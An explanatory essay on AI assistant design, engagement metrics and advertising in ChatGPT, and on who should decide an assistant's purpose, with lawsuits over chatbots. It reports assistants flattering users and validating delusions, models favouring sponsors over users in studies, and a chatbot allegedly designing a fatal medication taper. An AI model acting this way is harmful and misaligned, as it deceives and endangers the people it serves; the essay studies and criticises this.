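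High stakes don't always favour abstention, because some users have to act anyway. The scoring rule gives "I don't know" a zero, but being left without an answer can harm these users. If that harm is *c*, on the same scale, the threshold falls to (*k* − *c*)/(1 + *k*). With *k* at 3 and *c* at 1, it drops from 75% to 50%. Someone who must decide tonight whether to take a second dose, with no pharmacist to ask, may be better off with an answer that is 70% likely to be right, with its uncertainty made clear, than with none. Better still, the assistant could tell her which option would be safer if the answer were wrong, or ask the question that would settle the matter. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that right, wrong and "I don't know" are too few categories, and that the ideal penalty varies too much between users and uses to be practical.

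### Could users choose the threshold?

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests state the confidence threshold for answering in the prompt or the system message, which contains a developer's standing instructions to the model. A company could turn that instruction into a simple user setting that ranges from "give me your best guess" to "answer only if you're nearly certain".

Getting a model to follow a confidence setting is difficult. DeepSeek-V3 gave three wrong birthdays after being told to answer only if it knew. A setting of 90% is meant to ensure that at least 90% of the answers are right. If only 70% are, the setting is worse than having no setting, because it gives users a reason to stop checking. Outsiders could test a model by asking the same questions at several settings and counting the errors at each. Kalai and colleagues call the ability to pass such a test *behavioural calibration*,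 and wrote in 2025 that existing models might or might not have it.

Many people never change a setting, so most would still get the default. A single default would also work badly, because one conversation can need different thresholds for guessing. Dana might ask for ideas for a dinner party and then whether grapefruit is safe with a guest's heart medicine. She would want plenty of guesses about the menu but none about the medicine. The assistant would therefore have to judge the stakes of each question and use her setting only to adjust how readily it guesses.

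## What do AI companies say their assistants are for, and what do they measure?

Most people never change a setting, so the company decides how readily its assistant guesses and how often it disagrees. The company's published aims help predict those decisions, and so do its sources of revenue and the metrics its managers have to raise. In December 2025, ChatGPT carried no ads. Six months later, at its first Cannes advertising festival, OpenAI's answer to Drucker's question was that it was "clearly in the advertising business now", AdExchanger reported.

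### OpenAI's daily users

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), OpenAI told users that its goal "isn't to hold your attention". It said it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also watched whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, which it took as a sign that ChatGPT was useful.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's rules for how its models should behave, has a similar aim. The February 2025 version says the assistant may politely push back when a request conflicts with the user's best interests. In March 2026 OpenAI argued that publishing such rules gives people something concrete to examine, but rules for the model don't bind managers who have growth targets.

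By October 2025, OpenAI had a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. The goal was in a memo linked from a staff message that warned of severe competition, according to extracts from the New York Times investigation in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* adds that daily and weekly return rates had become the key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT.

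This doesn't contradict the August statement, in which OpenAI said openly that it watched return visits. But return visits are a less informative measure of the product once staff have to increase them, because staff will look for anything that does so. The flattering version of GPT‑4o had already shown that flattery can increase return visits.

A 5% rise in average daily users can also mean different things. Suppose 100 million people each open an assistant on 15 days out of 30, for an average of 50 million users a day. The company can reach 52.5 million by attracting 5 million more people with the same habits, or by getting its existing users to open the app on one extra day in every forty. The first probably means that more people find the assistant useful. The second might mean that too, or it might mean that the company sent more notifications.

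### Why people come back

Suppose two people each open an assistant every day for a month. Dana asks about a card statement one day, a recipe the next and a noise in her car the day after, and her questions get settled. The other user asks every day whether his former girlfriend's last message means she still loves him. The assistant finds some reason for hope each time, but his question never gets settled. A company counting daily visits would record 30 for each of them. It would have to look at the conversations or ask the two users to learn whether their questions were settled.

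Return visits can also fall because an assistant solved the user's problem. If it sorted out Dana's budget for good, she would have one less reason to open it. OpenAI made a similar point about time, writing that spending less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, and that its agent can book a doctor's appointment while the user is elsewhere.

OpenAI's figures suggest that dependence explains only a small part of its traffic. Slashdot quotes the company's estimate that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With the roughly 800 million users that its other estimates imply, that is about 1.2 million people. Even if all of them came every day, they would make up a very small share of daily users, so most return visits must come from people with ordinary needs or habits. For the same reason, the daily total is useless as a warning of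 growing dependence. If those 1.2 million people became more dependent, the total would hardly change, and any change would be toward the memo's goal.

### Anthropic's objection to the same figure

Anthropic announced in February 2026 that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of advertising. *Claude is a space to think* argues that ads would give the company a reason to maximise how long people use Claude and how often they return. It says neither is necessarily a sign that Claude helped them, and that the most useful conversation might be a short one. OpenAI, by contrast, treats return visits as evidence of usefulness.

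Anthropic illustrates the effect of ads with a user who mentions that he has trouble sleeping. An assistant without ads would consider possible causes such as stress, habits and the bedroom. One that depends on ads also has to consider whether this is a chance to sell something. In the constitution that guides Claude's training, Anthropic writes that Claude should be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to because the friendship does them good. The constitution also holds Claude to a stricter standard of honesty than most friends keep, ruling out even white lies.

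Anthropic still has an interest in regular visits, because it earns its money from business contracts and subscriptions, and a subscriber who stops opening Claude will eventually cancel. Its statement includes no figures for what its managers track. OpenAI's target became public because employees talked to reporters, so some of the contrast between the companies may come from what has leaked. Anthropic also leaves open the possibility that it will change its mind, and promises to explain why if it does.

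### Truth-seeking and companionship at xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says it wants its assistant Grok to be "maximally truth-seeking". In July 2025 it added companion characters to the Grok app. The best known is Ani, a flirtatious anime girl whose affection for the user grows as they talk. That November, Grok told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball star LeBron James, among other compliments. Musk blamed people who had manipulated it with their prompts.

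Grok's companions are easier to defend than its flattery of its owner. Someone who chooses Ani presumably knows that she isn't meant as a reference tool, so by Drucker's standard xAI is selling that user what he thinks he is buying, though it isn't what the company says Grok is for. The flattery fails by either standard, because no user came for it. Clever prompts may well have produced some of the flattering answers, but a truth-seeking assistant ought to resist such prompts.

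Google's approach to ads differs by product. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google had no current plans for ads in its Gemini app. Google does sell ads in its search engine's AI answers, and they appeared on 29.45% of commercial queries in one of its AI search products, according to Search Engine Land's *Study*. A person who asks both Google products which mattress to buy may not realise that only one of them carries ads.

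### Whose satisfaction pays

A company that sells subscriptions earns money when users decide another month is worth the price. This gives it a reason to be visibly useful, but also to flatter users without their noticing. An advertiser pays for a view, a click or a sale, so the most valuable user is one who is about to buy something. An employer pays for work and can often check it. A software firm, for example, soon learns whether the code runs, which gives a company like Anthropic a commercial reason to get code right. The employer's checks protect staff and customers less well when their interests differ from the employer's.

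dfewer, in *Advertising Will Change AI*, argues that an assistant with ads has to please advertisers as well as users, and that the advertisers have "the real money". That isn't true of ChatGPT yet. Advertising there reached an annual rate of $1 billion in August 2026, when ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so each was worth less than a dollar a year on average. Somebody on the cheapest paid plan, ChatGPT Go, pays $96 a year. The average includes people who see no ads, but advertisers would have to spend far more before they mattered as much per head as subscribers do.

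Advertising also gives a company more reason to improve its free version. Suppose the paid version is worth $30 a month to a user and the free one is worth $10. She will pay up to $20 for the upgrade. If the company improves the free version until it is worth $14 to her, she will pay only $16. Without ads, the company loses $4 a month per subscriber, so it has a reason to keep the free version mediocre. With ads, and with 15 free users for every subscriber, the company recovers that loss if the improvement brings in about 27 cents more ad revenue a month from each free user. By comparison, ChatGPT's entire ad revenue in August was about 8 cents per weekly user.

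*Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of these choices, finds that advertising can give more people a useful assistant while leaving others worse off, including subscribers who never see an ad. Middle-tier plans, which charge a fee but still carry some ads, are lower quality than they would be if the company sold only subscriptions. Ads make these plans less pleasant, so people will pay less for a better model, and the extra advertising income doesn't make up the difference. This result is theoretical, but ChatGPT Go, which costs $8 a month and carries ads, is this kind of plan.

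### Ads in ChatGPT

PPC Land reports that Altman postponed OpenAI's advertising in December 2025 so that staff could work on ChatGPT itself. OpenAI announced the ads six weeks later.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 16 January 2026 | OpenAI announces a test of ads and publishes five principles for them |
| 9 February | Ads begin for adults in the United States on the Free and Go plans |
| 26 March | Revenue passes a rate of $100 million a year |
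| May | Advertisers can buy ads themselves, and OpenAI plans pilots in five more countries |
| 31 August | Revenue reaches a rate of $1 billion a year, with ads in over 40 countries |
| 5 October | OpenAI introduces visual ads |
| 22 October | News reports put the programme in 89 countries |

In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads do not influence answers and are always separate and clearly labelled. It also says that advertisers never see conversations, that it will always offer some way to avoid ads, and that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The last promise does not cover return visits, the figure in the October memo.

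According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), free users can turn off ads in exchange for fewer messages a day. This is more generous than Meta's offer in Europe, where users had to pay to avoid ads. The share of users who accept OpenAI's offer would be a useful measure of how much they mind ads.

By March, OpenAI was reporting low dismissal rates and "no impact on consumer trust metrics". Both results suggest that users aren't very annoyed, but they are much weaker evidence about whether people are getting worse advice, since people tend to trust an assistant that misleads them agreeably. A low dismissal rate may also mean only that users scroll past.

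ChatGPT's ads started at the bottom of answers and have since moved closer to the conversation. *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reports a test of ads that fill the processing time between prompts, and an illustration in OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) shows ads appearing while the user waits for an image. *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (OpenAI, 2026) says OpenAI will explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach people in ChatGPT.

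Money is one likely reason. According to The Daily Upside, OpenAI had expected $2.5 billion from ads in 2026. If the annual rate never exceeded $1 billion before the end of August, ads had brought in less than $600 million by then. To earn the rest by the end of the year, OpenAI would have to sell ads at nearly six times the August rate. That shortfall would give it a strong reason to find new places for ads.

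Schneier and Sanders fear that this will end the way search did. In *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, published on Schneier on Security, they argue that two decades of advertising made Google's search engine serve the company's needs more than its users', and that paid results are sometimes indistinguishable from ordinary ones. I think this is the best argument against relying on the January principles, because ads could gradually become more "native" without any single step breaking them.

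### Do the ads leave the answers alone?

OpenAI's design keeps ads separate from answers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes a system in which one model reads the conversation and suggests possible ads, an auction picks the winner and sets the price, and another model writes a neutral introduction. The services, models and code are separate from those used to write the answer. This should stop an advertiser's bid from changing a reply as the model writes it. But over time, managers could still notice that some kinds of answer lead to more clicks and train the next model to favor them.

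Four outside researchers, Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa, used 91 simulated accounts to hold more than 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT, which showed them 3,602 ads. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that the ads were clearly separate from the answers. Accounts that simulated poorer users saw more ads. Each extra $1,000 of household income lowered the odds of an ad by about 2%, so a gap of $50,000 would lower them by about 64%. The researchers couldn't explain the income difference and found no evidence that OpenAI intended it.

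SE Ranking, a search marketing firm, came closer to testing whether ads influence the answers. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Serves Ads In Results On Irrelevant Topics, Data Shows* reports its finding that the advertiser was also a cited source in only 3.63% of ChatGPT's ad placements, compared with 11.53% in Google's AI Mode. A low figure is reassuring, but a higher one wouldn't prove influence either, because a bank that advertises loans may also have a good page about loans. About one ad in seven was unrelated to the prompt, as were more than half in categories such as news and politics. OpenAI had said that ads wouldn't be eligible to appear near politics during its test, though a commercial question in that category might not be political if, for example, it was about a newspaper subscription.

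Neither study tested whether advertising changes what ChatGPT recommends. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that ordinary users can't find out, since they have no access to the training. Outside researchers could partly test this by comparing ChatGPT's answers before and after a company starts advertising. If ChatGPT recommended a hotel chain in 30% of answers about a city beforehand, about 3,800 answers from each period would give them an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 33%. That would be a small job compared with 127,000 conversations. They would also need to track similar chains that didn't advertise, in case OpenAI updated the model in the meantime. Comparing free accounts with paid ones would be easier but less useful, because a model trained to favour advertisers might favour them on both.

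Laboratory tests show why the separation matters. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital system, gave 12 models 33 clinical cases, with or without a real, labelled drug ad just before the case. The models chose the advertised drug 35% of the time without the ad and 47.6% with it. In four cases they went from never choosing it to always choosing it. Only 29.9% of a sample of written answers mentioned the ad. Most of the shift seems to have been between reasonable treatments, and the ads didn't clearly push the models towards bad ones, so a doctor who checked a single answer would usually have found nothing wrong with it.

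The Mount Sinai result did not come from ChatGPT's ad system, which is supposed to keep ads out of the answering model's input and away from health questions. But in January OpenAI also said that users might soon be able to ask an ad questions directly. If the advertiser's claims then become part of the conversation, the result will be more relevant to ChatGPT's later answers there.

Models will also favour a sponsor if the company running them asks. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave models reasons to serve a company at the user's expense, and most did so in many of the situations. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much 83% of the time, and GPT 5.1 interrupted a purchase with sponsored options 94% of the time. These figures measure obedience to a hypothetical company, not how xAI or OpenAI actually instruct their assistants.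 *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) found that a short request from the user defeated the sponsored recommendations in 12 models, but users have to suspect something before they think of making it.

A user may not notice an ad that blends into the answer. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of ads inside AI answers, asks people separately which ad is easier to notice and which version they prefer overall. If they prefer the version whose ad they notice less, a company that chose its ad format by user ratings would end up with hidden ads. That is a good reason for a company to set its rule for labeling ads before choosing a format.

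### Friendly, quirky or candid

Since 2025 OpenAI has let customers choose a personality for ChatGPT, with options such as "candid", "quirky" and "friendly". This spares the company from picking one manner for both people who want an opponent and people who missed GPT‑4o. The compromise is attractive if the setting changes only the tone. For example, a friendly assistant can tell Dana that it sees why skipping card payments is tempting before warning her that the fees will cost her more than she saves, while a candid one can give only the warning.

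The experiments described earlier give some reason to doubt that an assistant's tone can be changed without affecting its accuracy. When Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher merely told models to be warm, some lost accuracy. Naveed and Fain reduced accuracy far more by telling a model to agree even when the facts were wrong. OpenAI's "friendly" setting presumably doesn't include that instruction, but neither team tested ChatGPT's personalities.

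OpenAI could do this by putting the same few thousand questions to each personality, half of them with a false belief attached. It would have to report each personality's results separately. If a tenth of users chose "friendly" and it got five more answers wrong in every hundred, the error rate for all users would rise by only half a percentage point, which would be easy to miss.

### Asking later

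OpenAI already measures what people do after they leave ChatGPT, but for advertisers. Its Pixel, a piece of code on the advertiser's website, helps record whether people who clicked an ad went on to buy. This lets OpenAI report that one online shop earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days. The post with that result includes no similar figure for ChatGPT's answers, such as how many people who followed its advice about a loan were glad they did 28 days later.

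In August 2025 OpenAI wrote that it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness, which would go beyond users' first reaction to an answer. The obvious method is a delayed survey, in which a company would pick conversations at random and ask users a month later whether they acted on the answer and would want the same answer again. The delay would give users time to see the consequences, such as Dana's first late fee.

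Few people would reply, and unhappy users might be more likely to. Suppose 300 of 1,000 users got bad advice. If a fifth of them reply and only a twentieth of the others do, the company receives 60 complaints and 35 favourable answers, so 63% of the replies are negative although only 30% of the advice was bad. The survey would exaggerate the problem, but it could still show which of two models gave worse advice, as long as each group replied at the same rate for both models. It would miss any mistakes that users hadn't yet discovered.

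Task completion is a better measure when a task has a clear end, such as making a booking. In conversation, companies may be tempted to count a task as complete when the user stops asking, but she may have got her answer or given up. Some tasks shouldn't end with an answer. OpenAI says that ChatGPT should help a user think through whether to break up with her boyfriend and leave the decision to her, so she might reasonably log off undecided.

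A company needs someone else to judge answers that users can't judge even later. OpenAI worked with more than 90 physicians to write scoring guides for long, complex conversations. A doctor can see that a soothing reply missed a warning sign that the patient may never learn about. But doctors disagree with one another, and a guide written for medicine doesn't help judge replies about a quarrel between sisters.

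To test a new model for sycophancy before release, the company presents it with false claims and bad plans and counts how often it goes along with them. The main advantage of these tests over surveys is that they don't depend on users' opinions. But someone still has to decide what score is bad enough to stop a launch, preferably before learning whether the model has improved in other ways, such as at coding.

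## Who should decide what an assistant is for?

A company needs some idea of what its assistant is for to decide how much flattery should stop a launch. Users could settle that through what they ask for, or the company could through its mission. The company could also adopt the standards of a profession such as medicine, in which the patient chooses the goal but not the diagnosis. An honesty rule would leave the purpose open and require the company to deliver what users think they are getting, or to correct them before they rely on it. US courts now face a version of this question in lawsuits over chatbots that people treated as confidants.

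### Let users decide

Mark Zuckerberg argued for user choice in April 2025, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how to keep people's relationships with AI healthy. He said, "People are smart. They know what's valuable in their lives." In his experience, when a company thinks a habit is bad but the user finds it valuable, the user is usually right and the company hasn't yet understood why. For example, people already used Meta's assistant to prepare for difficult talks with a girlfriend or a boss, which a cautious designer might have ruled out as too personal.

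Sam Altman framed the question as one of authority. In October 2025 he announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults under a "treat adult users like adults" principle (Butts, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT will soon allow ‘erotica’ for adults in major policy shift*). When critics objected, he compared the policy to R-rated films and said OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025).

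Both arguments have merit. A company that overrules Dana makes a decision nobody elected it to make, and it has less information than she does, because she has known her sister all her life and the assistant has only read three paragraphs about her.

Patel described himself as pretty libertarian about such things, but he doubted that people on TikTok would say they were happy with the time they spend there. Zuckerberg replied that people have a good sense of what they want and wouldn't want things competing for their attention all the time. His reply doesn't answer Patel, because people can keep watching things they would rather not watch.

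The argument from knowledge also has a gap. Dana knows far more than OpenAI about her sister, and she is the best judge of what she wants help with. But she knows far less than OpenAI about how often its assistant takes the user's side, so she may not be able to tell whether the reply was an honest opinion.

A defender of user choice can accept all this and still refuse to overrule Dana. If she lacks a fact, the company can tell her. In the classic example, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, the passer-by should warn him and let him choose. Philosophers call this soft paternalism, which permits interference only when a choice rests on ignorance or isn't really voluntary.

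Altman made a similar exception. Storyboard18's *OpenAI's Sam Altman clarifies "adult model" plans amid erotica backlash* (2025) quotes him saying that OpenAI would treat users in mental health crises "very differently from users who are not". The exception is sensible, but it still requires the company to judge from what users type whether they are in crisis.

### Let the mission decide

Suppose Dana and her sister disagree about whether their mother's will leaves the car to both of them. Each pastes the same paragraph into the same assistant and explains why she is right. If it agrees with each of them, both may give it a thumbs-up and still end up hiring lawyers. An assistant is useful in a dispute because the other side would get the same answer, and neither sister's rating measures that. So someone has to value truthfulness in an assistant for its own sake, or at least because it benefits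 everyone.

Learning is similar, except that the conflict is between one person's present and future interests. A company that only followed demand would not have built the maths tutor that gave the Turkish students hints instead of answers.

A company can use its mission to explain away any complaint. It can treat happy users as evidence that the mission is working and say that unhappy users don't yet know what is good for them. After an update made GPT‑4o flatter its users, OpenAI wrote that it was "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". OpenAI was right about that update, but a company that had stopped listening to its users could write the same sentence.

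A company can answer this objection by saying in advance what failure would look like. For example, it could commit to changing its tutor, instead of blaming the students, if they do no better on an independent exam after a year. This works for algebra but less well for a mission such as "truth-seeking", where the company may also decide what counts as true. Being free to leave also gives users some protection, but pupils whose school chose the product don't have that freedom.

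### Borrow from the professions

A man with a damaged knee tells his doctor that he wants to run a marathon in six weeks. The doctor may think this is foolish, but the patient decides what goal to pursue and how much risk to accept. She can help him train, tell him the risk and suggest a later race. But she judges what the scan shows, and she can't tell him the knee is healthy just because he wants it to be. Similarly, a lawyer's client decides whether to settle, and the lawyer doesn't misstate the law to make settling more attractive.

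This division keeps what is right in Zuckerberg's argument, since Dana decides what she wants from her relationship with her sister. It also takes some power from the company, because people outside it wrote the standards for a sound diagnosis.

But a doctor's authority rests on things an assistant lacks. She can examine the knee, she needs a licence, and she will probably see the patient again. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports a suit filed in October 2026 by the parents of a woman with epilepsy. They allege that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence when it designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive. If so, she received what looked like a doctor's plan without any of these safeguards.

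Many questions also fall outside any profession, such as who was right in a quarrel between sisters, which no test can settle. And professional standards can allow dishonesty. For much of the twentieth century, many doctors hid cancer diagnoses from patients, believing it was for the patients' own good.

An assistant can adopt the division of authority without claiming the title. It would accept the user's goal, refuse to misstate the facts, and say which facts it can't establish and who could. A doctor who couldn't examine the woman with epilepsy would presumably have declined to write the schedule and sent her to someone who could. When a user describes a quarrel, the assistant can say it has heard only one side.

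### An honesty rule

The honesty rule turns Drucker's observation about customers into a duty. A company must deliver what users think they are buying, or correct the belief before they rely on it. To follow the rule, the company has to know what Dana believes about the product, not what is good for her, and it can estimate her beliefs by asking a sample of users. The rule also permits products that a stricter company would refuse to make, such as horoscopes and flirtatious companions, as long as buyers know what they are getting.

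The duty to correct users' mistaken beliefs has to be limited to beliefs that would change what somebody does and that the company encouraged or could foresee. Users have countless mistaken beliefs about assistants, and an assistant that corrected them all would never get to the question. It doesn't matter if Dana is wrong about which state the computers are in, but if she wrongly believes that the assistant would have told her sister the same thing, she may stop speaking to her sister because of it.

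A company could also comply with little effort, by lowering expectations in a notice nobody reads. To prevent this, somebody has to check what users believe afterwards. Suppose 600 of 1,000 users think an assistant judges quarrels impartially when it doesn't, and 570 still think so after a notice appears. The company has then corrected only 30 of the 600 users who were mistaken.

The honesty rule can't replace the other three answers, because it provides no purpose. A perfectly honest company still has to choose between building a tutor and building an answer machine. The rule limits how a company may pursue whichever purpose it chooses:

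- Users may choose flattery, but the company can't cite their choice if they thought they were choosing an honest opinion.
- A company may pursue a mission that annoys people, as Stack Overflow did under rules anyone could read. It may not deceive them for the mission's sake, as OkCupid did when it showed false match scores to find out whether the real ones worked.
- An assistant may be as firm as a doctor about facts, but it may not let users think that a doctor has looked at their case.

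### Choosing a tone and choosing facts

Dana can ask for a gentle answer about skipping card payments, but she can't choose whether the bank charges a late fee, and a gentle answer may leave the fee out. Counting false statements wouldn't catch the omission, so a company would have to ask readers of a gentle version and a blunt one what they believe after reading. If readers of the gentle version are less likely to know about the fee, the setting affects what users learn as well as the tone.

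Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a lawsuit by a Florida pastor. He alleges that ChatGPT gave him inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. He may have wanted a religious tone, but ChatGPT could have used that tone while advising him to see a doctor that day.

### Three requests

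| Request | Users decide | Mission decides | Professional model | Honesty rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise for a weak business plan | Praise it | Point out the flaws | Help with the goal and report the flaws | Praise it only if she knows it isn't an assessment |
| Comfort after a bereavement | Comfort him | Comfort him, with a risk of unwanted corrections | Comfort him and answer his questions truthfully | Comfort him without false statements he may act on |
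| Homework answers | Give them | Give hints | Ask whether the goal is to learn or to finish | Give them if she knows she will learn less |

Dana plans to leave a job that pays $3,000 a month to walk dogs. She would keep $15 after costs from each one-hour walk. To match her pay, she would need 200 walks a month, or about nine every working day, and most owners want theirs around midday.

Say she gives the plan a 30% chance of working and asks an assistant what it thinks. She assumes that it praises 90% of good plans and 20% of bad ones, so praise should raise her estimate to

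(0.3 × 0.9) ÷ (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.27 ÷ 0.41 ≈ 66%

If the assistant praises every plan, its praise is no evidence about hers, and the right estimate is still 30%. She may resign because her own estimate is now higher. She has mistaken flattery for judgement, and the flattery isn't excused because she asked for an opinion and enjoyed the answer.

On the morning of her first day, she might instead ask for a pep talk, knowing that the assistant would encourage anybody. Her estimate stays at 30%, and she leaves in a better mood. The company can distinguish the two cases by considering whether she would mind learning how the assistant produced the praise. Informed consent isn't a complete answer, because praise may influence people even when they know it is automatic, which is a good reason to keep pep talks away from the decision to resign.

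The professional model does best here because it gives Dana something she can use. If she walked three dogs at a time and still kept $15 for each, about three outings a day would replace her salary. An assistant that only praised or condemned the plan would not have worked that out.

The mission can do more damage when a user is grieving. Paul's father has died suddenly at 48, and Paul asks an assistant for comfort. An assistant that valued truth above everything might mention that an earlier ambulance could have helped. The honesty rule doesn't require this, because Paul isn't relying on any belief about the ambulance. If he asks whether his father suffered, the assistant can answer kindly and truthfully that it can't know, but that people usually lose consciousness within seconds when the heart stops.

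Then Paul asks whether he needs to worry about his own heart. Some heart conditions run in families, and doctors often advise close relatives to get checked after a sudden death at that age. Telling him he has nothing to worry about would comfort him tonight, but it could lead him to skip a check that would save his life. He needs to know that he should get checked, though he can wait until after the funeral to book the appointment.

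Paul might also ask the assistant for a letter in his father's voice. He knows the assistant is writing it, so nobody has deceived him. But if the letter forgives him for an old quarrel and he starts to treat it as evidence of what his father felt, the assistant should gently remind him that it wrote the letter.

Homework is the hardest of the three cases for the honesty rule. A student who asks for the answers knows she is getting answers, but she may not know how much less she will learn, and an assistant can tell her that in one sentence. Once told, an adult studying Spanish for pleasure can do as she likes, but a 15-year-old is less free to give up her own education, and Altman's principle expressly covers only adults. Her teacher also expects the homework to be the student's own work. The honesty rule protects the user from being misled, and the teacher isn't the user, so any duty to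 the teacher must come from elsewhere, such as the school's rules.

Schools and parents therefore also have a claim to decide, and they may disagree. *Parents sue Google to force Gemini out of US classrooms* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that parents are asking a federal court to remove Gemini from classroom products that over 150 million students use worldwide. In a separate case, a North Carolina couple allege that Gemini on school-issued laptops led their 13-year-old daughter into a "life-threatening obsession", according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*. User choice can't justify much of what happens after a school gives a child the assistant.

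### What the law compares

The European Union's AI Act defines a system's *intended purpose* as the use that its provider intends, as specified in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales statements and technical documents. *Reasonably foreseeable misuse* is use outside that purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, will have to assess the risks of both once those duties take effect.

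Because advertising counts, a company can't safely market an assistant as a friend and call it a research tool in the manual. It also can't ignore a use merely because it never planned for it. OpenAI wrote in May 2025 that people had started using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which had not been a primary focus, so it could hardly call such use unforeseeable afterward. But most conversation with a general assistant falls outside the Act's high-risk categories, so the two definitions help Dana less than they might appear to. A separate rule, closer to the honesty rule, requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless that is obvious.

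US product liability law, which varies by state, gives more weight to the buyer. Under California's *consumer-expectations test*, a product is defectively designed if it performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. This test is close to Drucker's question, but it covers only safety. Product liability mainly covers injuries and property damage, so if an assistant's bad advice costs Dana $80 in late fees, she will usually need another kind of claim.

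Under this test, a sharp knife isn't defective, because people expect knives to cut them. Likewise, if everyone came to expect chatbots to encourage delusions, a chatbot that did so would be harder to challenge. California therefore has a second test, under which a design can be defective because its risks outweigh its benefits, whatever consumers expect.

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares. It said that customers could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The words "bereavement fares" in its reply linked to a page with the correct rule, which did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for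 the refund, but Air Canada refused.

The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot said. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just a part of the airline's website. It found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't. It awarded $650.88 in damages. (The itemised fares in the decision imply $670.88, because two of its sums are off by $10.)

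Moffatt's case fits the honesty rule almost exactly. The company caused the customer's false belief, and the correction was one click away, but the customer didn't get it before the purchase. The case also shows why tone and facts should be judged separately, because no amount of sympathy for a bereaved customer could have made up for the wrong refund rule. But Business Law Today points out that a tribunal decided the case, not a court. The facts were also unusually simple, since the chatbot was describing its owner's policy. If a general assistant misstated another company's refund rules, it would be harder to decide who owed the customer what.

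### Suits over chatbots as confidants

No such simple rule decides the cases about people who confided in a chatbot. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a character on the app Character.AI. A federal judge let most of the claims proceed in May 2025. *How US Courts Are Shaping the Legal Framework for AI* says that these included negligence and failure to warn, and that the judge was cautious about extending free-speech protection to a chatbot's output so early in the case. According to Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, Google and Character.AI's maker agreed in January 2026 to settle this and other suits over harm to minors, so no jury will decide whether the design was defective.

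The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that they allege ChatGPT systematically isolated him from the people who loved him. OpenAI denies causing his death. It says he had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

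Raine's case is one of twelve that a California court coordinated in February 2026. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) lists the claims, which include reinforcing delusions and endorsing suicidal thoughts. The cases were still at an early stage in August, when the judge approved the lawyers who will lead for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

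Of the ten suits against OpenAI and Character.AI's maker known by the end of 2025, six concerned adults and four concerned minors, according to Frances and Pierre (2026). Age checks alone would not have prevented the alleged harm to the adults. The principle of treating adults as adults doesn't settle the claims either, because an adult who is losing touch with reality is much like Mill's man who starts across a bridge without knowing it is unsafe.

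*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes suits that eight state attorneys general filed on 14 October, after Florida had sued in June. The attorneys general mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims. They also say it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and they cite the chatbot's sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement. Texas also sued in October, under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

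These claims are about whether what a company said matched what it sold, so they are closer to the honesty rule than the product liability cases are. They may also be easier to prove. Raine's family has to persuade a jury that ChatGPT contributed to his death, despite evidence of earlier risk factors. A state that alleges deception can generally rely on what the company said and what it knew at the time. Companies can still raise free speech as a defence in either kind of case, and no appeals court has settled how far it protects a chatbot's answers.

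### What disclaimers can do

A disclaimer can correct a simple misunderstanding, such as that a person is typing the replies. It can also tell users about a limit they wouldn't otherwise suspect, such as that the assistant knows nothing after a certain date. In court, a clear warning helps a company defend against a claim that it failed to warn users.

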